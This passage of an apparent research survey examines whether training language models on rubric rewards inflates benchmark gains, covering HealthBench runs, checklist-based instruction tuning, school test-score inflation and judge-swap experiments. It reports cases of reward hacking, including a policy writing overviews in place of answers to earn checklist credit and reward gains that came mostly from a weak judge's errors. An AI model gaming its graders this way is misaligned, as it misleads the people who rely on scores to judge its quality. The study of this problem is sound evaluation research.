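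These estimates depend on the better judges being right. If the same trick misleads every judge, some judge error will be counted as rubric gap. If it also misleads them without the rubric, that error will be counted as quality. As Cronbach and Meehl's thermometer suggests, the rubric-free verdict could also be the worse measure, for instance if it misses a dangerous omission that the rubric would catch. A preference between two answers also doesn't convert neatly into rubric points. Such comparisons are better at showing whether quality rose or fell than at showing what fraction of the gain was real.

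### Why sharing could inflate progress

The case for suspicion has five premises:

1. The criteria cover only part of what makes an answer good, and the judge sometimes credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet.
2. Among models that nobody has trained on such criteria, the score still tracks quality fairly well, because models that do well on the listed points tend to do well on the unlisted ones.
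3. Reinforcement learning makes whatever raises the score more probable, and receives no signal about the unlisted points.
4. Some of the changes that raise the score leave quality as it was or lower it, and the policy finds them.
5. The test has similar criteria and the same judge, so it credits those changes too.

If all five are true, the measured gain will tend to overstate the gain in quality, even on held-out prompts.

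The first premise is true of all four benchmarks described above, and readers can check the fifth premise in a paper's description of its methods. WildBench's close match with human votes gives some support to the second. The third follows from how GRPO works, though a penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how much the policy can change. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, which only experiments can settle. Even if it is true, the argument establishes only the direction of the error, not its size, so a policy could exploit a few flaws in the judge and still have become much better.

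### Teaching to a good test

Developers can reply that training on good criteria is simply teaching. If a criterion rewards asking where the user lives before giving vaccine advice, a model that learns to ask has improved. Physicians wrote tens of thousands of such criteria for HealthBench, and a model that meets more of them in new conversations has presumably learned something physicians value. On this view, developers should fix a rubric if one of its criteria rewards the wrong thing, and training on the corrected rubric is fine.

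In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this side. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as word limits and required keywords. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated checklists, and another language model judged the answers against them. They then tested the trained model on IFEval, a benchmark that uses ordinary programs to check whether answers follow the instructions. The score rose from 73.9 to 84.2 per cent after training with a small judge, and to 85.0 with a larger one. Persuasive wording doesn't affect a program that counts words, so judge error in training can't explain this gain. But the training prompts used the same 25 types of instruction as IFEval, so the result applies to those types rather than to good answers in general.

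American education researchers have argued over the same question for decades. In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) uses the example of a 40-word vocabulary test. The words matter only as a sample of the thousands a person might know, and they work well as a sample. But if a teacher spends the term on exactly those words, scores will rise sharply while the pupils' vocabulary hardly grows. Replacing the words with better ones wouldn't help, because all 40 are already good test items.

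In Education Week (2008), Koretz applies this to tests that closely match the curriculum. Any test has to leave out most of a subject, and high stakes give teachers a reason to neglect what it leaves out. He had already argued in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005) that a good match between test and curriculum is not enough to prevent inflated scores.

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) defines score inflation as a rise in scores beyond what better mastery of the subject would justify. Researchers usually detect it with an audit test, a second test of much the same subject that has few or no consequences for the school. If pupils have learned more, scores on both tests should rise. In Kentucky, researchers compared the state's test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test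 that covers similar skills (Education Week, 2008). *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) reports that many such studies find that scores rise on the test that has consequences, but rise much more slowly or not at all on the audit test.

Carey, whose objection Education Week (2008) discusses, disputes this reading and attributes the gap to a mismatch between state and national standards. Neal concedes that the two tests never cover identical content, so a gap doesn't prove inflation, but he finds many of the results hard to explain without it. Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, blames poor test security instead of high stakes. If poor security were also the cause in rubric training, cleanly separating training prompts from test prompts would remove most of the problem. If Koretz is right, inflation should persist after that split and show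 up only when the criteria or the judge change.

Koretz and Béguin also describe how inflation arises, in terms that fit rubrics well. They give each element of performance two weights. The test weight is how much the score changes when performance on that element alone changes. The inference weight is how important the element is to the conclusion people draw from the score. In the chest-pain example, under the first formula, telling the user to call emergency services has a test weight of 10/23, or 0.43, and naming risk factors has a test weight of 3/23, or 0.13. Being short enough for a frightened person to use has a test weight of 0, though many readers would give it a substantial inference weight.

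Teachers can exploit the difference between these weights in two ways. In *reallocation*, they move effort from elements with a low test weight to elements with a high one. Pupils really improve on the tested elements, but the total score no longer represents the subject. In *coaching*, they focus on details that don't matter. One preparation book advises pupils to try the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 on right-angled triangles, because test writers like whole numbers. Coaching distorts the results on individual elements as well as the total score.

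Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher on scoring rubrics in schools: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." In rubric training, reallocation would appear as a rubric gap, since the policy does meet the criteria it concentrates on. Coaching could appear as judge error if certain phrases trigger undeserved credit, or as a rubric gap if a stock disclaimer technically satisfies a criterion.

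Neal traces the problem to features that make tests reliable. Test makers reuse questions, often a fifth or more of the previous year's test, and keep formats uniform so that they can compare one year with the next. This does no harm until someone has a reason to study the pattern. He recommends two separate systems, one to measure pupils and one to reward teachers. Koretz and Béguin would instead hide audit questions inside the main test, some covering neglected content and others presenting familiar content in an unfamiliar way. For a rubric, the equivalent would be extra criteria that never enter the reward.

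Audits are easier with models than with pupils in one respect, because researchers can regrade the model answers that earned the original score, while pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Choosing an audit that measures the right thing is just as difficult with models.

Neal adds that coaching for a university entrance test may leave the ranking of applicants roughly intact if stronger applicants learn the tricks at least as easily as weaker ones. Similarly, a leaderboard based on a rubric benchmark might still rank models correctly when every developer trains on similar rubrics, even though the scores exaggerate how much the models have all improved.

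### What happens when a proxy becomes the target

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, often summarised as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Koretz and Béguin cite Campbell's law, a similar idea from the social sciences that the more an indicator is used for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. They add that this is no reason to abandon such systems, because the net effect can still be strongly positive.

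Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). One large reward model played the part of true human preferences. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimised policies against these imperfect copies. The copy's score kept rising, while the true score rose, levelled off and eventually fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the true gain:

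**true gain = d × (α − β log d)**

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. α reflects how useful the copy is at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors begin to dominate. The true gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and better copies gave higher peaks.

If rubric training behaves similarly, most of the early gain will be quality, and the two bracketed terms in the identity will grow later. But the experiment can't show where the peak lies for a rubric or whether a typical run reaches it, because the models were small by current standards and their reward was a single learned number without criteria.

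*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. When every possible policy is available, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. No realistic rubric meets either condition. With a limited set of policies, an imperfect proxy can be unhackable. Even when a proxy is hackable, the theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, and training may never find it. The result therefore makes the fourth premise above plausible for any rubric but doesn't establish it for a particular run.

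### Why a longer checklist is not enough

One obvious remedy is to write more criteria. Dash and colleagues analysed how much this can achieve by comparing a single yes/no verdict on the whole answer with a reward equal to the share of K checklist questions that the judge answers "yes". Their ideal reward is 1 for an answer that meets every requirement and 0 for any other. A reward can differ from this ideal because of random noise or systematic bias.

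Longer checklists reduce the noise. If the judge's mistakes on different questions are independent, the variance of the score on a K-question checklist is at most 1/(4K), so the standard deviation is at most 0.22 with 5 questions and 0.11 with 20. The benefit is smaller if mistakes are positively correlated, for instance because the judge accepts whatever an answer claims about itself. With a correlation of 0.2, the upper bound on the standard deviation is 0.30 for 5 questions and 0.24 for 20, and it never falls below 0.22 however long the checklist is.

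The lean is a different matter. For any answer, the average score is:

**expected score = (1 − q) + (p + q − 1) × share of requirements met**

Here p is the share of met requirements that the judge credits, and q is the share of unmet ones that it rejects. The formula doesn't include K, so adding questions doesn't change the bias unless it changes p or q. For the smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, p was 0.87 and q was 0.72. An answer that meets four of five requirements would score 0.76 on average, when the ideal is 0. The bias alone gives a squared error of 0.57, while a single verdict by the same judge has a total squared error of 0.34, so the checklist is worse for this answer at any length. For an answer that meets one of five requirements, the checklist is better, with a squared error of at most 0.21.

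This analysis counts all partial credit as error. That makes sense for "write exactly three bullet points", but a health answer that meets four criteria out of five usually deserves some credit. The point about length still applies to health rubrics, because forty questions about what an answer should include give no weight to whether it is too long to use. If a judge scores every question too high, averaging the scores doesn't remove the error.

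Dash and colleagues also varied the source of the checklists while keeping GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. After 200 training steps, the IFEval score was 75.1 per cent with checklists from the untrained policy, 82.4 with those from DeepSeek-R1 and 85.9 with the true list of requirements. Poor checklists combined two requirements in one question, left some out or added some that were not in the prompt.

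Splitting the task into questions helped most when the judge was weak. In longer runs with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, checklists led to a score of 84.2 per cent on IFEval, compared with 80.8 per cent for single verdicts. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, single verdicts did slightly better, at 85.6 per cent compared with 85.0 per cent for checklists.

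## Published training runs and the gains they report

HealthBench is the easiest of the four benchmarks to train on, because each of its 5,000 public prompts comes with a rubric. Some research groups have trained on its conversations, others have written criteria in the same style, and others have used it only as a test. The meaning of a higher score depends on how closely the training resembled the test.

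### Training on the easier conversations

Ye and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Ant Group published their run in September 2025. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside HealthBench Hard and tested it on the 1,000 in Hard.

Ye and colleagues first trained the model to reproduce the ideal answers that HealthBench supplies for most conversations. Its score on HealthBench Hard fell from 0.199 to almost zero, with the open model Kimi K2 as judge. They link the drop to the lack of written-out reasoning in the training answers. The ideal answers may also omit points that the rubrics reward, as physicians' own answers did.

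Reinforcement learning worked far better, raising the score on Hard from 0.147 to 0.446. A fixed copy of Qwen3-32B judged the answers during training, and GPT-4.1 judged the final test. In a second version, the policy judged its own answers, so the judge changed with every update. This version scored 0.486, or 0.500 when the model judged with the same randomness it used for answering. GPT-5's published score is 0.462.

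A model that grades its own answers during training could become a more lenient grader. Ye and colleagues checked for this with HealthBench's test for graders and found that the model's agreement with physicians did not decline. That test uses a fixed set of answers, so it can't rule out that the model became more lenient towards its own. The final scores are better evidence because they were assigned by GPT-4.1, which took no part in the training.

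Answers grew longer during training, and in both versions they reached the 6,144-token limit within 700 to 800 of about 1,250 steps. The self-judging version's score on HealthBench Hard continued to rise after that, so length can't fully explain the gain. Overall, 82.5 per cent of answers scored higher than before. Completeness and context awareness improved greatly, but communication quality fell because the answers became less concise and readable. Few HealthBench criteria concern communication, so a policy can become much less clear and still score higher overall.

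Ye and colleagues present the French question about tetanus boosters as one example of improvement. The trained model's answer, which scored 1, has 15 numbered sections and four summaries. It tells people whose last booster was less than ten years ago that they can wait, but a few lines later it tells anyone who can't reach a health professional to get a booster as soon as possible if more than five years have passed. The user would still not know whether to follow the five-year or the ten-year limit.

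None of the rubric's three criteria penalises that contradiction, so it is an example of the rubric gap. The 8 points for clarifying where the user lives are also debatable, because the answer mostly assumes France, though it adds some advice for other countries and offers at the end to find local contacts if the user names a country or city.

The comparison with GPT-5 is also uneven. Ye and colleagues trained their model for ten passes over 4,000 HealthBench rubrics, which probably included many of the consensus criteria that recur in HealthBench Hard. OpenAI may or may not have trained GPT-5 on anything similar. When Ye and colleagues replaced the HealthBench conversations with 4,000 synthetic ones, the score still rose, but by less. They attribute the difference to the quality of the expert rubrics, but a closer match between those rubrics and the test would have the same effect.

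### Two other splits of HealthBench

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) split HealthBench at random into 4,000 training conversations and 1,000 test conversations. Because the split is random, the test conversations resemble the training ones in difficulty as well as origin, so this is an easier test of generalisation than training on easy conversations and testing on hard ones.

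Lan and colleagues compared ways of using the verdicts in training. Some of their models trained on the usual weighted sum. Others trained on one type of criterion at a time, starting with completeness, then accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication. Training on one type at a time gave higher scores at every model size, from 0.576 against 0.556 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.788 against 0.762 for one with 14 billion. These scores are much higher than Ant Group's, but the test is easier, and Qwen3-32B, a more lenient judge than GPT-4.1, apparently graded both the training and the test.

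Their explanation is that a weighted sum averages out differences between answers. Within a group of answers to one prompt, the combined reward had a variance of 0.10, while rewards for single types had variances of 0.16 to 0.20. Lower variance can't be the full reason, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores the scale. Training on one type at a time may also help because a gain in completeness can no longer offset a loss in accuracy.

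*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, Apple, 2026) reports almost no gain from rubric rewards. The researchers trained models on 2,000 HealthBench conversations, used 500 to choose the best version of each model and tested on the other 2,500. GPT-4.1 supplied both the rewards and the test scores, which should have favored the trained models. Yet GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 0.169 to 0.193, left Qwen2.5-14B's at 0.27 and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.141 to 0.116.

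The two companies' set-ups differ in too many ways to say why one run succeeded and the other didn't. Ant Group's model was larger and newer, and it trained for more than 1,200 steps. In all three of Apple's GRPO runs, the best checkpoint on the validation conversations came after only 50 steps. Apple's 7-billion-parameter model continued to write short answers, averaging 1,157 to 1,700 characters depending on the training method. Bablani and colleagues themselves blame the reward, which gives the policy only one number for a whole answer.

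Their alternative uses the same criteria without a judge. A copy of the model with the rubric in its prompt acts as a teacher. The student writes an answer without the rubric, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The best versions scored 0.215, 0.347 and 0.213 for the three models. Because training used no judge, the policy could not learn a judge's weaknesses. The gains could still include a rubric gap, since the teacher's prompt contained the criteria.

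### Rubrics modelled on HealthBench

A group can also use HealthBench's criteria without training on its conversations. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took medical dialogues from other datasets and had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write a rubric for each one. They searched the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset for similar cases. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 the full rubrics of the three closest cases, along with 15 related criteria, and told it to write new criteria rather than copy them.

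They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with Qwen3-30B as the judge. With GPT-4.1 as the test judge, the model's score on Hard rose from 0.070 to 0.275 after training on about 2,000 dialogues, to 0.336 with 8,000 and to 0.373 with 28,000. The last score is nearly three times GPT-4.1's own score on Hard, 0.132, although the trained model has only 4 billion parameters.

The total gain of 0.30 equals the gain in Ant Group's run with a fixed judge, even though Wang and colleagues' policy never trained on a HealthBench conversation. The models are different, so the match may be a coincidence, but a large gain clearly doesn't require training on HealthBench's prompts.

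Completeness rose from 0.01 to 0.49, context awareness from 0 to 0.31, and accuracy from 0.24 to 0.38. The policy had learned to include much more and to ask for missing information. But communication quality fell from 0.58 to 0.42, which Wang and colleagues attribute to safety requirements in the rubrics.

The HealthBench examples seem to have mattered a lot. In a smaller experiment with another judge, the untrained model scored 0.072. Training with rubrics that a model wrote without the examples raised the score to 0.107, while rubrics based on the examples raised it to 0.179. Wang and colleagues point out that the examples made the criteria more specific to each case, with far fewer near-duplicates across cases. But criteria modelled on HealthBench's own would also fit a HealthBench test better, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

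In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) at the health technology group Optum AI reduced the physicians' criteria to a short list that works for many prompts. They grouped the criteria for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes, by meaning and wrote one general criterion for each of the 29 groups. One is that the response should not invent clinical information that the user hasn't reported. A language model picks the relevant criteria for each prompt, about 11 or 12 on average. The reward adds 1 for each good behaviour, subtracts 1 for each fault and divides the total by the number of criteria.

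Yang and colleagues then tested the physicians' original rubrics. On health data tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 with the 29 criteria from HealthBench, 0.321 with criteria that a language model wrote for each prompt, and 0.278 with a single general criterion about following instructions. The HealthBench criteria therefore raised the score by only 0.024 over criteria that a model could write without them.

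Even that small advantage may come partly from overlap, because Yang and colleagues separated the training and test conversations but perhaps not their criteria. Two experts checked 500 assignments of criteria to groups, 10 per cent of the total, so the team must have sorted about 5,000 criteria. HealthBench's 477 health data conversations average 10.5 criteria each, which also comes to about 5,000. If these are the same criteria, the 29 general criteria also summarise the rubrics of the test conversations.

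Testing on CSEDB, a Chinese medical benchmark with its own authors and way of organising criteria, avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues' reward led to higher CSEDB scores than the other rewards they compared, for both model sizes they trained.

Their final answers also became shorter, averaging 364 tokens, compared with 683 before training and 425 after training on the physicians' own rubrics. One of the 29 criteria is that a response should not be long or redundant, which probably helped. In one example, a user asks the model to turn a short account of a child's ear infection into a clinical note. The original model suggested examination findings, such as a bulging eardrum, that nobody had reported. The trained model's note was clearly better, since it was much shorter and kept to the facts, and the score rose from −0.25 to 0.82.

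Yang and colleagues also put the relevant criteria into GPT-5's prompt, without any training. Its score for awareness of context more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.50, and its accuracy score rose from 0.64 to 0.69. GPT-5 could evidently already do much of what the criteria required, and did so once they were in the prompt. Some of the gain from training on rubrics probably has a similar explanation. The policy may be learning which of its existing abilities earn points, which is useful if the criteria are right but doesn't add medical knowledge.

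### Rubrics from other sources

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated their own rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following, instead of using HealthBench's. Several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, drafted criteria for each prompt after seeing a sample answer. A model merged the drafts, then compared two very good answers and added criteria to separate an excellent answer from an exceptional one. The medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria.

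The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate high-scoring answers from GPT-5.1, then used reinforcement learning with the open model gpt-oss-120B as judge. The Qwen model's score on the full HealthBench rose from 0.228 to 0.693, compared with a published 0.672 for GPT-5. With reinforcement learning alone, it reached 0.662. The base model had no training as a chatbot, which makes the gain look larger than it is. The official chat version of the same model scores 0.467.

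In Li and colleagues' run, communication quality rose along with accuracy and completeness, unlike in the runs by Ant Group and by Wang and colleagues. This may be partly because Li and colleagues deducted points from overlong answers.

The model trained on RubricHub scored 86.2 per cent on ResearchQA, which uses rubrics to grade answers to research questions, ahead of GPT-5's 77.6. On GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions with fixed answers, it scored 58.5 per cent, behind GPT-5's 85.7. A gap is not surprising because the tests measure different abilities, but some of RubricHub's science prompts also come from ResearchQA, so training and test shared a pool of prompts as well as a grading method.

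Li and colleagues also compared their rubrics with those from Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained the same base model on that paper's medical questions, and it scored 0.477 on HealthBench with the original rubrics and 0.621 with newly generated ones. On ResearchQA, the new rubrics raised the score from 76.7 to 82.5 per cent. Since the questions stayed the same, these differences must come from the rubrics. The new ones may describe good answers better. They may also include more requirements, and so push answers towards the completeness that HealthBench rewards.

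At the other extreme, OpenAI's fine-tuning guide uses one HealthBench criterion and 12 synthetic prompts. A model that scores higher on this criterion has learned to ask for more context, which helps when a user leaves out something important. This could do harm in an emergency, when the first sentence should tell the user to get help, and the reward has no other criterion that would penalise the delay.

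### Checklists for following instructions

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these runs outside medicine. Its checklists were written for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, which also supplied WildBench's tasks.

Viswanathan and colleagues made a checklist for each instruction by first having four models of different sizes answer it, so that the answers would vary in quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then used the answers to write yes/no questions about the ways they could fail, and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. For the instruction to make a sentence with "dense", one question asks whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and another whether the sentence is coherent and grammatical (weight 75). Asking a model to turn the instruction directly into questions is simpler,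 but the resulting checklist tends to repeat the instruction.

In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a general overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. These overviews evidently earned credit on the checklists, a clear case of reward hacking. In response, the researchers added the same item to every checklist, with the full weight of 100, requiring the answer to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone.

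Scoring an answer takes several steps:

1. The judge, again Qwen2.5-72B, gives the answer a mark from 0 to 100 on each question. It does this 25 times, and the average counts.
2. If a program can check the question exactly, the program gives 0 or 100, and the result is the average of the program's mark and the judge's.
3. The total is the average over all questions, weighted by importance.

Suppose an answer to the "dense" instruction gets 100 from the program and 90 from the judge on the first question, for an average of 95, and 60 on the second. The questions have weights of 100 and 75, so the total, leaving aside the item common to all checklists, is (100 × 95 + 75 × 60)/175, or 80. Combining the judge and the program protects against mistakes by either. In one example, a program that checked whether a text was in Spanish accepted a string of garbled characters from several languages,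 while the judge gave it 0.

The policy wrote two answers to each instruction, and the researchers kept the 40 per cent of pairs that differed most on at least one question. They then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than GRPO. DPO makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Because the policy wrote all its answers before training started, it had less opportunity to find weaknesses in the reward by trial and error than it would have had under GRPO.

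Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 78.1 to 84.1 per cent on InFoBench and from 77.3 to 78.6 per cent on IFEval. InFoBench, like the training, uses yes/no questions and a language model as judge, while IFEval uses programs to check the answers. The larger gain on InFoBench could still be real, because InFoBench covers many more kinds of requirement. The gain on IFEval is also small enough to be partly noise, since the researchers saw moderate variation between their models on that test.

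When Viswanathan and colleagues used the same judge without a checklist, the InFoBench score fell to 76.1, so the checklist made a large difference when training with this judge. But training with ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model with no checklist, gave a score of 83.5, almost as high as training with checklists. A policy can therefore do well on InFoBench without training on anything that resembles its questions. On IFEval, ArmoRM lowered the score to 76.0.

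Viswanathan and colleagues didn't test on WildBench, so the source it shares with their training prompts matters little for these results. It would matter to anyone who tested the policy on WildBench, because the policy trained on many similar prompts. The link with InFoBench is more direct, because the researchers compared their two ways of writing checklists on its 500 instructions. They didn't train on these instructions, but they used the results to help confirm their training method. This probably had little effect on their InFoBench score, as both kinds of checklist led to about 84 per cent.

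*AdvancedIF* (2025) presents a benchmark of more than 1,600 prompts with expert-written rubrics, along with a training method that uses rubrics as rewards, and reports a gain of 6.7 percentage points on the benchmark. Because the same team created both, its view of what it means to follow instructions shapes both the reward and the test, even if the training and test prompts are entirely separate.

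### What the training and the tests still shared

The table lists what each run had in common with its test. All HealthBench scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Run | Trained on | Tested on | Judge in training and test | Still shared | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ye and colleagues | 4,000 easier HealthBench conversations | HealthBench Hard | Qwen3-32B or the policy itself; GPT-4.1 | Pool of prompts, authors of criteria, formula | 0.147 to 0.446, or 0.500 with self-judging |
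| Lan and colleagues | 4,000 random HealthBench conversations | The other 1,000 | Qwen3-32B; apparently the same | Pool, authors, judge | 0.762 with a weighted sum, 0.788 with one type at a time (largest model) |
| Bablani and colleagues (GRPO) | 2,000 HealthBench conversations | 2,500 others | GPT-4.1 for both | Everything except the items | 0.169 to 0.193; 0.269 to 0.268; 0.141 to 0.116 |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 28,000 other medical dialogues | HealthBench Hard | Qwen3-30B; GPT-4.1 | Model for the criteria, weighted points | 0.070 to 0.373 |
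| Yang and colleagues | HealthBench health data tasks | Other health data tasks, Hard and CSEDB | A language model; GPT-4.1 | Source of the criteria (not for CSEDB) | 0.345, against 0.321 with model-written criteria (Qwen3-8B, health data tasks) |
| Li and colleagues | About 110,000 prompts from many sources | HealthBench and eight other tests | gpt-oss-120B; official HealthBench protocol | Weighted criteria; for ResearchQA, also the pool | 0.228 to 0.693 on HealthBench |
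| Viswanathan and colleagues | 130,000 WildChat instructions | InFoBench, IFEval and three others | Qwen2.5-72B and programs; varies by test | Yes/no questions, for InFoBench | 78.1 to 84.1% on InFoBench; 77.3 to 78.6% on IFEval |

Policies trained on rubric rewards make large gains on HealthBench even when its prompts, criteria writers and judge differ from those used in training. What a policy learns from a rubric reward therefore carries over to prompts it has never seen. Memorised answers and tricks that work on only one judge can't explain these gains, though tricks that work on most language-model judges could still contribute. Apple's GRPO results show that even a reward identical to the test score doesn't guarantee progress.

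It is unclear how much of these gains reflects better quality. In Ant Group's run, the measured gain with self-judging was 0.353. That figure could reflect much better health advice, or advice that is only slightly better but covers many more of the points that tend to appear in HealthBench's rubrics. The loss of communication quality is evidence of a trade-off, but the rubrics contain too few communication criteria to measure its size.

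The work on instruction following comes closer to an answer because it includes tests without a checklist. On Arena-Hard, a judge decides which of two answers is better overall. Checklist training raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 51.3 to 54.6 per cent, and from 42.8 to 48.4 per cent after an adjustment for style, so formatting and length don't fully explain the gain. Li and colleagues' chat model rose from 5.2 to 65.6 on a newer version of Arena-Hard with reinforcement learning alone, though it again started as a base model with no chat training. The main results of the health runs are all rubric scores.

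## Experiments that change the judge

The gains in the health runs depend on language models' verdicts about which criteria an answer meets. Several research groups have used a second judge to find out how much of a gain comes from wrong verdicts.

### How much scores depend on the judge

Changing the judge can change a model's score substantially, even without any training. Ye and colleagues had three judges grade the untrained Qwen3-32B on HealthBench Hard. It scored 0.288 when it judged itself, 0.250 with Kimi K2 and 0.147 with GPT-4.1. The judges differed much less in accuracy, scoring 0.670, 0.693 and 0.709 respectively on HealthBench's test for judges, where 1 would be perfect agreement with physicians.

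Dash and colleagues' formula for checklist scores implies that a moderately inaccurate judge can double a low score. Suppose an answer meets 15 per cent of its equally weighted criteria, and the judge wrongly credits a fifth of the unmet criteria and misses a tenth of the met ones. The answer scores 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.9, or 0.305, instead of 0.15. On a hard test most criteria are unmet, so the judge has many more chances to give false credit than to withhold deserved credit. With the same judge, an answer that meets 90 per cent of its criteria would score 0.83 instead of 0.9.

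If those error rates stayed the same during training, the judge's scores would understate progress. A true rise from 0.15 to 0.45 would appear as one from 0.305 to 0.515, a gain of 0.21 instead of 0.30. In Ye and colleagues' run with a fixed judge, the weaker judges gave higher scores than GPT-4.1 throughout, but the scores from all three showed the same upward trend.

Changing the judge can shift some models' scores more than others. *Autorubric* reports scores for three AI research agents on 65 questions with 931 criteria. When the judge was changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Gemini 3 Flash, the score of OpenAI's agent rose from 0.62 to 0.77, while the Grok 3 agent's rose from 0.58 to 0.62. OpenAI's lead over Grok therefore grew from 0.04 to 0.15, although the answers and criteria were the same.

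Judges can disagree about whether training helped at all. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained six open models to imitate medical answers, then had three judges compare each model with its original version on 516 clinical cases. Counting ties as half a win, the trained EuroLLM-9B's win rate on the same answers was 34 per cent with Qwen3.8-27B as judge, 51 per cent with Gemma-4-31B and 71 per cent with Muse-Glimmer-30B. For the largest model, Apertus-70B, all three judges put the win rate between 84 and 91 per cent, so judges can agree when the difference is large enough. These judges gave an overall preference without a rubric, and specific criteria might have made them agree more.

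### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment on how a judge's mistakes affect a policy trained against it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times with GRPO, twice on 12,519 medical prompts and twice on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt and went through the whole set five times. The two runs in each field differed only in the training judge, which was GPT-4o mini in one and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in the other.

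The researchers chose these judges after testing several candidates on answers from the untrained policy. They compared each candidate's verdicts with the majority verdict of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: false credit | Medicine: missed credit | Science: false credit | Science: missed credit |
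| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

Every judge in the table gave too much credit more often than too little. Qwen3-30B-A3B was by far the most lenient, yet InfiMed-ORBIT trained with a Qwen3-30B judge, perhaps a different version, and still made a large gain when graded by GPT-4.1. Leniency alone doesn't necessarily ruin a reward, because giving all 16 answers in a group the same undeserved credit doesn't change their advantages.

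During training, a panel of the three frontier models graded the policy's answers, but its grades did not affect the reward. The panel used the same criteria, formula and grading prompt as the training judge. It counted a criterion as met only if all three models agreed.

With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the reward rose sharply in both medicine and science, but the panel's score soon levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. The policy did meet more criteria at first under this weak judge, but the later increases in reward were almost entirely judge error. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the reward and the panel's score stayed close throughout.

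Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The prompts were new, the criteria came from physicians, and the judge had not been used in training or in the panel. The untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge reached 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The final gain with the weak judge was still about 60 per cent of the gain with the strong one.

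### The exploitation rate

To measure the problem at the level of single criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts in each field. They looked only at newly credited criteria, those that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

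**exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria**

This invented example uses the positive criteria from the chest-pain rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel judges who say "met" at step 125 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the user to call emergency services | 10 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
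| Lists the warning signs of a heart attack | 5 | met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | 5 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Names common risk factors | 3 | not met | met | 1 of 3 |

The judge newly credits three criteria, with a total weight of 18. The panel unanimously rejects only the question about how long the pain has lasted, which has a weight of 5, so the rate is 5/18, or 28 per cent. The warning signs don't count because the judge had already credited them at step 100. The risk factors don't count as an error because one panel judge accepted them. If a majority were enough, they would count, and the rate would be 8/18, or 44 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their figures as lower bounds.

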